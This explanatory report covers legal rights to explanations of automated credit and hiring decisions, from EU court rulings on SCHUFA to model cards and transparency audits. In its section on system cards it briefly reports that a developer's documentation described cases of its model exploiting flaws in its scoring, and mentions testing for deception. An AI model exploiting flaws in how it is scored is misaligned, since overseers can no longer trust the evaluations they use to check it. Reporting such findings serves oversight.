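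In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to have a decision explained. The European Parliament had wanted such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give people information about the "logic" of automated decisions when it obtains their data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so the "logic" must be how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they should mean the same thing there. On this reading, a bank could send every applicant the same description of its system.

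Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, above all to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that anyone could separate a system's logic from its individual decisions. Someone who knows the weights of the toy credit-scoring network and an applicant's three inputs can calculate that applicant's score and see what lowered it. This second argument is good for small models but poor for deep networks, where someone could have the full logic and learn nothing from it. The first argument, that people must be able to use the information, holds for models of any size and eventually prevailed.

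Judges first had to settle who makes the decision when a bank buys a score from another company. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) describes how banks used to refer rejected applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

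In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, closed this gap in a case about a refused loan. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, it held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise only the bank would owe applicants an explanation, even though the bureau is the one that has it. The judgment did not settle how much the explanation must contain.

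### What a company has to disclose

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. When she asked why, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the judgment, the score it sent her nevertheless indicated very good credit standing.

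An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough. The customer asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the bureau comply. The city refused because it thought the bureau had already met its obligation, although the bureau had sent her nothing new since the ruling.

She went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. This included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. To let her check all this, the bureau would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

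The CJEU did not adopt this list. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and that Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This largely vindicated Selbst and Powles. However complex the system, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

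Under this ruling, a company that uses a deep network cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understands the network. But it may be able to meet the duty by rerunning the customer's file with some entries changed, which requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. That would fit oddly with the court's reasoning, because the judges wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, and Freiesleben and colleagues showed that a counterfactual is poor evidence that a prediction was wrong. It is more useful for planning a second application or objecting to one of the criteria.

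The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" could be stricter. A surrogate model describes principles that only resemble the network's own. If a bank sent customers such a description, or reasons written by a language model, without testing them against the system's behaviour, it might be explaining a procedure it had never used. The CJEU did not discuss such explanations, and SCHUFA could explain its scores if it chose to. The law would be harder to apply to a lender whose own engineers cannot say why a network refused someone.

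Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that further details were a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

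An official or judge can therefore check whether an explanation is true, but the customer often cannot. The Austrian customer could tell something was wrong only because she had been refused despite a good score. If the bureau had sent her a low score and a false reason for it, she would have had no cause for suspicion.

### Proving that a score mattered

People can use this right only if an automated decision was made about them, and they may not know whether one was. Courts in Austria and Germany ruled on this problem in 2026.

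In the Austrian case, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he asked the credit bureau for information in April 2021. The data protection authority and a lower court agreed that he was entitled to an explanation. The court reasoned that the bureau's customers used its scores to decide how to deal with people. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned the decision, leaving him without a right to an explanation. It held that the mere possibility of harm was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that anyone had based a particular decision about him on the score.

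Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar rule in October 2026 but made the proof much easier. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. In 2023, SCHUFA sent them letters listing their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). Tables showed the probability that the person would pay and the default risk for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know the method behind the tables. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, but SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice sent all four cases back to Dresden.

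Claimants must show that the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), however, they initially need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Applicants cannot see the bank's internal records, so a stricter rule would have made the right almost useless. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

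Where the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Rijo reports that SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. The 2023 letters did not explain enough, but the court in Dresden still has to decide how much detail is necessary. The judges also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. If no lender receives that score, it cannot have caused a refusal.

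Hubrig objects that people can now examine a scoring system only after it has harmed them. Vaassen's argument about planning supports this, since someone saving for a house needs to know what affects their credit score before a bank refuses them. The courts can reply that Article 22 is about decisions, and that there is no decision until someone uses the score.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR give such people some help, because they require organisations that make automated decisions to provide information about the logic without waiting for a refusal. The CJEU treats these duties and Article 15 as a whole. The saver needs only general rules to plan, so a good notice could help, but it would have to explain how much each factor matters rather than just list "income, debts and payment history".

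A lower German court had already been more specific about what an explanation should contain. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to state what a claimant's score would have been without each item of data (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). An authority could check SCHUFA's answer by running the calculation again, but the answer can mislead when items overlap. Suppose a borrower has two missed payments on file, and either one is enough to cap the score at 60 out of 100. Removing only one leaves the score at 60, so SCHUFA's answer would suggest that neither matters, even though removing both might raise the score to 90. SCHUFA would have to test combinations of items to find this out, and a file with 20 items contains 190 pairs.

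### Newer European rules

Since 20 November 2026, people refused consumer credit in the EU have had an easier way to get an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most personal loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, applies when a lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

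Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that the directive's duty to explain applies as long as automated processing is "involved" in the decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign each refusal, and the borrower need not prove that the score was decisive. But Górski finds the content of the right unclear, because an explanation of the "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. Since the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, Górski expects the GDPR to guide its interpretation. If so, the CJEU's GDPR rulings on plain language and trade secrets should also help borrowers.

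Countries had to pass national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025. Germany missed that deadline. The Bundestag committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), dates from April 2026.

Germany's data protection law also has a new rule on scoring, section 37a, which came into force on 20 November 2026. After the CJEU classed scoring as an automated decision, credit bureaus needed a legal basis for it. The industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim of legal certainty but objected to a draft that banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban would protect every borrower from being scored on their address, including those who would never ask for an explanation. A borrower who relied on an explanation might learn that their neighbourhood had lowered their score, and then have to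 argue about it alone.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems for recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output correctly. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

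In the experiments, recruiters and doctors often followed wrong advice that they were free to overrule, which gives some reason to doubt that these rules will produce good oversight. A company can easily show an inspector that its software has an override button, but it is much harder to show that staff press it in the right cases.

Article 86 gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from most of the systems in Annex III, even if the system did not decide alone. The decision must also have a serious effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. However, the article applies only where no other EU law provides such a right, and Górski concludes that it does not apply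 to credit scoring.

This right could help the carer whom the hospital's network ranked 40th out of 300. But the hospital might answer that software ranked the applications, the recruiter interviewed the top ten, and those ten had managed larger budgets. This answer arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it would not reveal that the network penalised a two-year career gap. To require the hospital to disclose this penalty, a court would have to interpret the "main elements" by their purpose, as the CJEU did with "meaningful information". No such case will arise soon, because the EU has postponed these rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

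The EU may also loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. The new text would clarify that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make full automation easier to justify, but people would keep their right to contest the decision, and the proposal would not abolish the right to explanation.

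In the same package, the Commission proposes letting organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, a change that could affect more borrowers. According to the law firm Loschelder (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that people may use this right for purposes other than checking whether their data is processed lawfully. The claimant in that case wanted to prepare a lawsuit to recover money. Under the proposal, someone who was refused a loan and wanted evidence against the bank might have to defend their motives before getting any explanation. These changes were still proposals when Loschelder wrote in March 2026.

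### The United States and elsewhere

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and it cannot merely say that the applicant's score was too low.

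The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a decision, even if applicants would not see their relevance. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. A lender may cite "length of residence," for example, without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

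For systems that award points for each factor, the commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. If an applicant gets 20 points for credit card use and 25 for length of credit history, the lender would compare each score with the average for that factor.

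| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card use | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 45 | 48 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on card use and 20 short on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 30 and 23, so card use is the main reason. Both methods are lawful. With only a few factors, the notice would list both reasons, but with fifty factors, the two methods could produce quite different lists of four. The choice of baseline affected the Shapley values in the loan example in the same way.

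A deep network does not score factors separately, so a lender needs another method to find the reasons for a decision. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that lenders may not use algorithms that are too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not pick the closest reason on a sample form if it is not the actual reason.

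The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so a lender that cannot say why it refused someone credit breaks the law. But American borrowers no longer have a clear official statement that complexity is no defence, as Europeans do from the CJEU.

Colorado is extending similar duties beyond credit. Its law SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 AI act that never came into force. The new law covers automated systems that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. People who receive an unfavourable decision will be able to learn what part the system played, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

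Quebec law comes closer to giving people a right to know the reasons for a particular decision. Since September 2023, it has required a company that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means to tell them, on request, what personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors behind the decision. Like the GDPR's Article 22, the rule doesn't cover decisions in which an employee plays a real part.

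France has a stricter rule for its public agencies. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may base a decision on an algorithm alone only if the agency can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The agency also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training might meet the second condition, but the agency would struggle to explain the network's decisions well enough to meet the first. Vredenburgh similarly holds that some decisions are too serious for an opaque procedure, but the council's rule covers every fully automated decision by an agency, whatever the stakes.

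### One refused borrower

Suppose a woman in Leipzig applies in December 2026 for a €9,000 loan to replace her car. The bank obtains her SCHUFA score and refuses her ten minutes later. Her SCHUFA file wrongly shows a €6,000 loan that she paid off in the spring. She could proceed as follows:

1. She reads the refusal. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the bank must tell her if it used automated processing, and that she can have a person assess her application. If it refused her because of a credit database, it must also tell her which one.
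2. She asks the bank to explain its assessment and to review the decision.
3. She asks SCHUFA for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR. SCHUFA normally has a month to reply. She finds the old loan and demands a correction.
4. She asks SCHUFA how it weighed her data, and encloses the refusal and the date on which the bank received her score. Under the German judgments, a court would presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise.
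5. If SCHUFA says that the answer is a trade secret, she complains to the data protection authority or sues. SCHUFA must then show the authority or court the information it wants to withhold.

In this example, the third step solves most of her problem. She only has to see her file, without any explanation of the model, and the bank can then reconsider her application using the right figures.

Now suppose that every entry is correct, and that her score is low partly because she has had several addresses, which SCHUFA's old scores took into account. Her data would look harmless to her, and only an explanation would reveal the reason for the low score. She could then tell the bank that she had moved for work each time and had never missed a payment. The bank might accept this, but the law only requires it to listen and review the decision.

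If the bank answers her within a few weeks, she may still get the car, but if she has to sue SCHUFA, she could wait for years, as the Austrian phone customer did. So for most borrowers, the new right against the lender is probably more useful than the right against the credit bureau, even though the bureau knows more about the score.

### Hollow compliance

Górski argues that a company can comply with these laws without helping anyone, and calls such compliance a "regulatory fiction". Explanation methods mainly serve the engineers who build and repair models. A bank that passes the output of these methods on to customers may give them a list of numerical weights that they cannot interpret and that may not describe the model accurately.

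Górski would require a justification as well as a technical explanation. The lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how they led to the refusal. Polish judges often rely on expert witnesses, but they cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside credit score should meet the same standard. Babic and colleagues would replace explanations with justifications. Górski's position is stronger, because a bank that does not know what lowered a score cannot honestly justify acting on it.

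The evidence that people cannot use technical explanations supports a narrower conclusion than Górski's. It comes largely from studies of lawyers, who were unsure what to make of passages that LIME, SHAP and similar methods had marked as important. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. These findings are good reasons not to send people the raw output of such methods, and the CJEU's demand for plain language should already prevent that. But the studies did not test whether a borrower can understand a sentence such as "with one missed payment fewer, we would have approved the loan".

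Even a readable explanation may be false. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues reviewed what several areas of European law require of explanations, including the GDPR, product liability and the duty of company managers to check advice before following it. They found that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them. The main weaknesses were that explanations may be incorrect and that they lack estimates of how far to trust them. These weaknesses became a more serious legal problem in 2025, when the CJEU ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.

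The court cases contain more direct evidence that companies can appear to comply without giving a real explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" looked like an explanation, and the officials in Vienna accepted it. SCHUFA's letters contained tables of ratings but did not explain how it had weighed them. It took years of litigation to establish that neither answer was adequate.

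A company that sent such an answer today could not use complexity as an excuse or keep its trade secrets from a judge, and in Germany the customer would not have to prove what had happened inside the bank. These gains are real, but only for people who know their rights and persist. Rulings don't show how often a request leads to a corrected score or a reversed refusal, but regulators could find out by collecting those figures from lenders and credit bureaus.

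The clearest practical change so far is SCHUFA's new score, which also affects people who never asked for an explanation. SCHUFA's old scores used more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek's *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025). Since the spring of 2026, the company has been replacing them with a score based on twelve published criteria. Blasek lists the CJEU's case law and the draft of section 37a among the reasons for SCHUFA's new openness. Legal pressure therefore seems to have led the company to simplify its model, as Rudin recommends, instead of only adding explanations to the old one.

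Published criteria also help people plan before a bank refuses them, which the German judgments do not guarantee. But Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA says, and by June 2026 vzbv was reporting consumer complaints that it was hard to understand.

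## Model documentation and audits of its quality

SCHUFA's twelve published criteria describe its model as a whole, so every borrower gets the same information. Model documentation also describes a model as a whole. Developers state what the model is for, what data they trained it on and how often it errs in tests, but not why it gave a particular output. They can document even a network that nobody can explain, because they can measure its errors with only test cases that have known answers.

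### Model cards and datasheets

The best-known format is the model card, a document of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

A model's test results matter most, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to break them down by group and by combinations of groups. They recall a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of not hiring Black women. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work, and the judges reasoned that it could not have discriminated because it hired both women and Black people. Separate hiring figures for women and for Black people would have hidden the problem.

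One of the sample cards covers a program that scores how "toxic" online comments are. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. Users had already noticed the fault. Mitchell and colleagues think developers who routinely wrote cards might find some of these faults earlier.

A datasheet documents a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics. Their questions cover seven topics: the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, recommended uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set. A bank would have to answer that its repayment records leave out every applicant it refused.

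Gebru and colleagues want people to answer a datasheet's questions by hand, because answering should make them think about what they are doing while they can still change it. The researchers also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### A sample card for a credit model

An invented bank might publish this card:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | The bank's own neural network, version 3, March 2026. Uses 40 items from the application form and credit file, none of them about pending property sales. |
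| Intended use | Personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates. |
| Factors | Age, in two groups. Disability and recent arrival in the country not tested. |
| Metrics | Share of reliable borrowers refused and share of defaulters approved, if the bank lends at scores above 0.6. |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 of the bank's loans from 2023 and 2024, with known outcomes. |
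| Training data | 180,000 of the bank's earlier loans. |
| Quantitative analyses | See the next table. |
| Ethical considerations | Younger people often have short credit histories, which may lower their scores unfairly. |
| Caveats and recommendations | The test covers only people who received a loan. Repeat it every year. |

The results by age group are:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
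| Borrowers who repaid | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Of these, the model would have refused | 360 (20%) | 608 (8%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, the model would have approved | 60 (30%) | 160 (40%) |

The model gets 88% of all these cases right, but this overall figure doesn't show that reliable borrowers under 30 are two and a half times as likely to be refused as reliable older ones. Publishing only the share of refusals that were mistaken would not reveal the difference either, because that share is 72% in both groups. The model would have refused 500 younger borrowers, of whom 360 repaid, and 848 older ones, of whom 608 repaid. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend listing all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developers tried hardest to reduce.

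A loan officer could learn from this card not to use the model for mortgages and to look carefully at younger applicants who fall just below the cut-off. The officer who knows about a pending house sale can confirm from the card that the network has no data on such sales, but cannot see how much weight the network gave to the data it did have.

An auditor could ask for the 10,000 test cases, recalculate the figures, and ask why the bank tested for age but not disability. But the card alone does not show whether the figures are correct, or whether short credit histories explain the gap between the age groups.

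A 24-year-old refused a loan would learn from the model card that the model rejects one in five reliable borrowers of about her age. She could take that figure to a regulator or a consumer organisation, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped people affected by models would do. But the card would not show what had lowered her own score, what to change before applying again, or whether the bank had confused her file with someone else's.

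### System cards and safety frameworks

Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards with single-purpose models in mind, such as smile detectors. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the format predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. AI laboratories now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, with their leading models.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared what five developers had published about their models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 described the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make it misbehave, and tests for deception and for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail about the system as a whole, including the risks of letting the model act on its own, studies of its internal workings,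 and cases where it had exploited flaws in its scoring.

A bank could not learn from any of this how often a lending assistant built on one of these models would refuse reliable borrowers. That rate depends on the bank's instructions, cut-off and applicants, so the bank would have to run its own tests and write its own card.

Unlike model documentation, a safety framework describes a laboratory's process. It sets out which dangers the laboratory will test for, what results would make it add safeguards or delay a release, and who decides. A laboratory could follow an excellent framework and still publish nothing about how its model treats younger borrowers. Publishing accurate error rates does not by itself mean that a bank has a plan to reduce them.

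### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty to document models that judge people. Developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, will have to write technical documentation covering the points in Annex IV. These include the system's purpose, its main design choices, what it optimises, how the developers tested it, and how accurate it is for the particular groups it will be used on. Annex IV also includes datasheets on the training data. Like the Act's other postponed rules for Annex III systems, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

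The EU AI Act will not entitle a refused applicant to read a system's technical documentation. Developers must keep it for the authorities, and the organisations that use the system receive separate instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. The public will be able to see a shorter entry in an EU database. Developers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III there, and public agencies must register their use of them, but a private bank that uses another developer's system does not have to register its use.

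Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies includes a Model Documentation Form to help them comply. The form covers a model's size and design, its licence and intended uses, and how the company trained it, including the kinds of data and the amount of computing power and energy used. Model makers give some of this information to companies that build products on the model, and the rest only to regulators who request it. A separate chapter of the code, on safety, commits makers of the most powerful models to writing a safety framework.

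The US state laws deal mostly with company processes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. They must also publish a short report with each new model that includes its intended uses. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could obey all three laws without publishing anything that helps someone who was refused a loan or a job.

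### Audits of what developers disclose

Model cards were voluntary for most developers, and many wrote poor ones or none. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, although these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

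| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed, which overseers and decision subjects need to know. Evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues consider essential. Keywords can only show that a section exists, so these figures may overstate how much useful information there was. For example, about 85% of the environmental sections appeared to come from the template of an automatic model-building tool.

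Lack of time is a poor reason not to write a model card. As an experiment, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes for each. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. The bank's card would have taken more than 40 minutes, because testing a model on several groups of people takes much longer than describing it.

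Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 more recent cards from the same site and found a similar imbalance. More than 90% covered the model's design, while about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to compare models.

The largest developers disclose more about their safety tests than about what they used to build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company states its main sources of training data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40.

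That drop overstates how much less open companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and added some secretive companies. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. However, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

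A transparency score also depends heavily on what the researchers ask about. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best-documented developers, at about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues put it joint last. Mamirov and colleagues gave almost half the marks for tests of safety and serious risks, while Wan and colleagues asked much more about data, computing power and how people use the models. Mamirov and colleagues' scores are also less reliable, because three language models assigned them by majority vote after an automated web search, at a total cost of less than $3 for 50 models.

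Test results are often impossible to check even when companies publish them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompts. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. An auditor should therefore want to rerun the invented bank's test before trusting its figures.

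These audits cover models that developers share or sell openly, not the private models that banks and employers use to score people. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the documentation that matters most to a rejected applicant.

Public registers of government algorithms are supposed to list the systems that officials use on citizens, but early checks found them far from complete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the national register. From 2024, UK central government departments had to publish records of their algorithms, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

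A complete register could have helped in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. If the tax authority had published its model's indicators in 2013, anyone could have seen that the model used citizenship, which a regulator revealed only in 2020. An entry stating that the authority "uses data to select applications for checks" would not have shown this.

### Publishing the design instead of explaining decisions

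Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that good documentation can justify even the decisions of a system that nobody can explain. They ask institutions to publish four things, which they illustrate with a face recognition system that keeps terrorists out of a stadium:

- the goal, in this case preventing an attack without turning away too many fans or treating any group unfairly;
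- how the developers turned the goal into numbers, for example by counting a terrorist let in as no worse than a fan kept out;
- how well the system performs, including its error rates for different groups;
- proof that the stadium applies the same system to everyone.

Critics could then dispute each part. Security experts might object that letting in a terrorist is far worse than keeping out a fan. Studying why the system stopped one person would not reveal how its designers had weighed these two errors.

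The same is true of the invented bank. Its model would have refused 380 people who defaulted, but also 968 who repaid, or about five reliable borrowers for every two defaulters. Citizens can debate whether this trade-off is acceptable. If the bank told the 24-year-old only that two more years of credit history would have got her the loan, she would not learn about the trade-off or about the higher refusal rate for younger people. Loi and colleagues make this objection to counterfactual explanations in general, which tell people what counted against them but not whether it should count against anyone.

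They then argue that the decisions are justified too, including the mistaken ones. No system can predict perfectly, and collecting more information may cost too much or invade people's privacy. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that if a society's institutions are just and it applies their rules consistently, the resulting distribution of goods is just, whatever it is. Similarly, if a system has justified goals, meets them well enough and treats everyone by the same rules, a reliable borrower is not wronged when it refuses her a loan. Making an exception for her would be unfair to others, just as it would be unfair for a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery to let the head physician's son skip the draw and be treated.

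Proof that an institution ran the same program on every file is a good reply to someone who wants special treatment, but many people who contest a decision want the institution to apply its own rules to the right facts. The borrower in Leipzig, whose file wrongly showed a €6,000 loan, was not asking for an exception. Her bank could provide this proof, and it would be valid even though her file was wrong.

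Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal takes the point of view of society, not of the particular person whom a decision affects, and they do not claim that it does everything people want from explanations. But their comparison with just institutions suggests that it needs something more. They note that people can go to court to test whether an institution has applied the law consistently, and they would replace this test with a technical proof for systems too complex to follow. A court also hears evidence about the facts, which such a proof leaves out. If the chance to be heard is part of what makes an institution's procedures just, an institution that offers only a published design and a proof of consistency has not fully justified its decisions.

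Published figures can also fail to show a wrong that affects many people, because the developers choose which groups to test. The hospital in the hiring example could have published careful results by sex, age and ethnicity without discovering that its network penalised carers. It learned this only by rerunning one applicant's file. It could then add carers to the groups on its next model card and find out how many others had lost an interview for the same reason.
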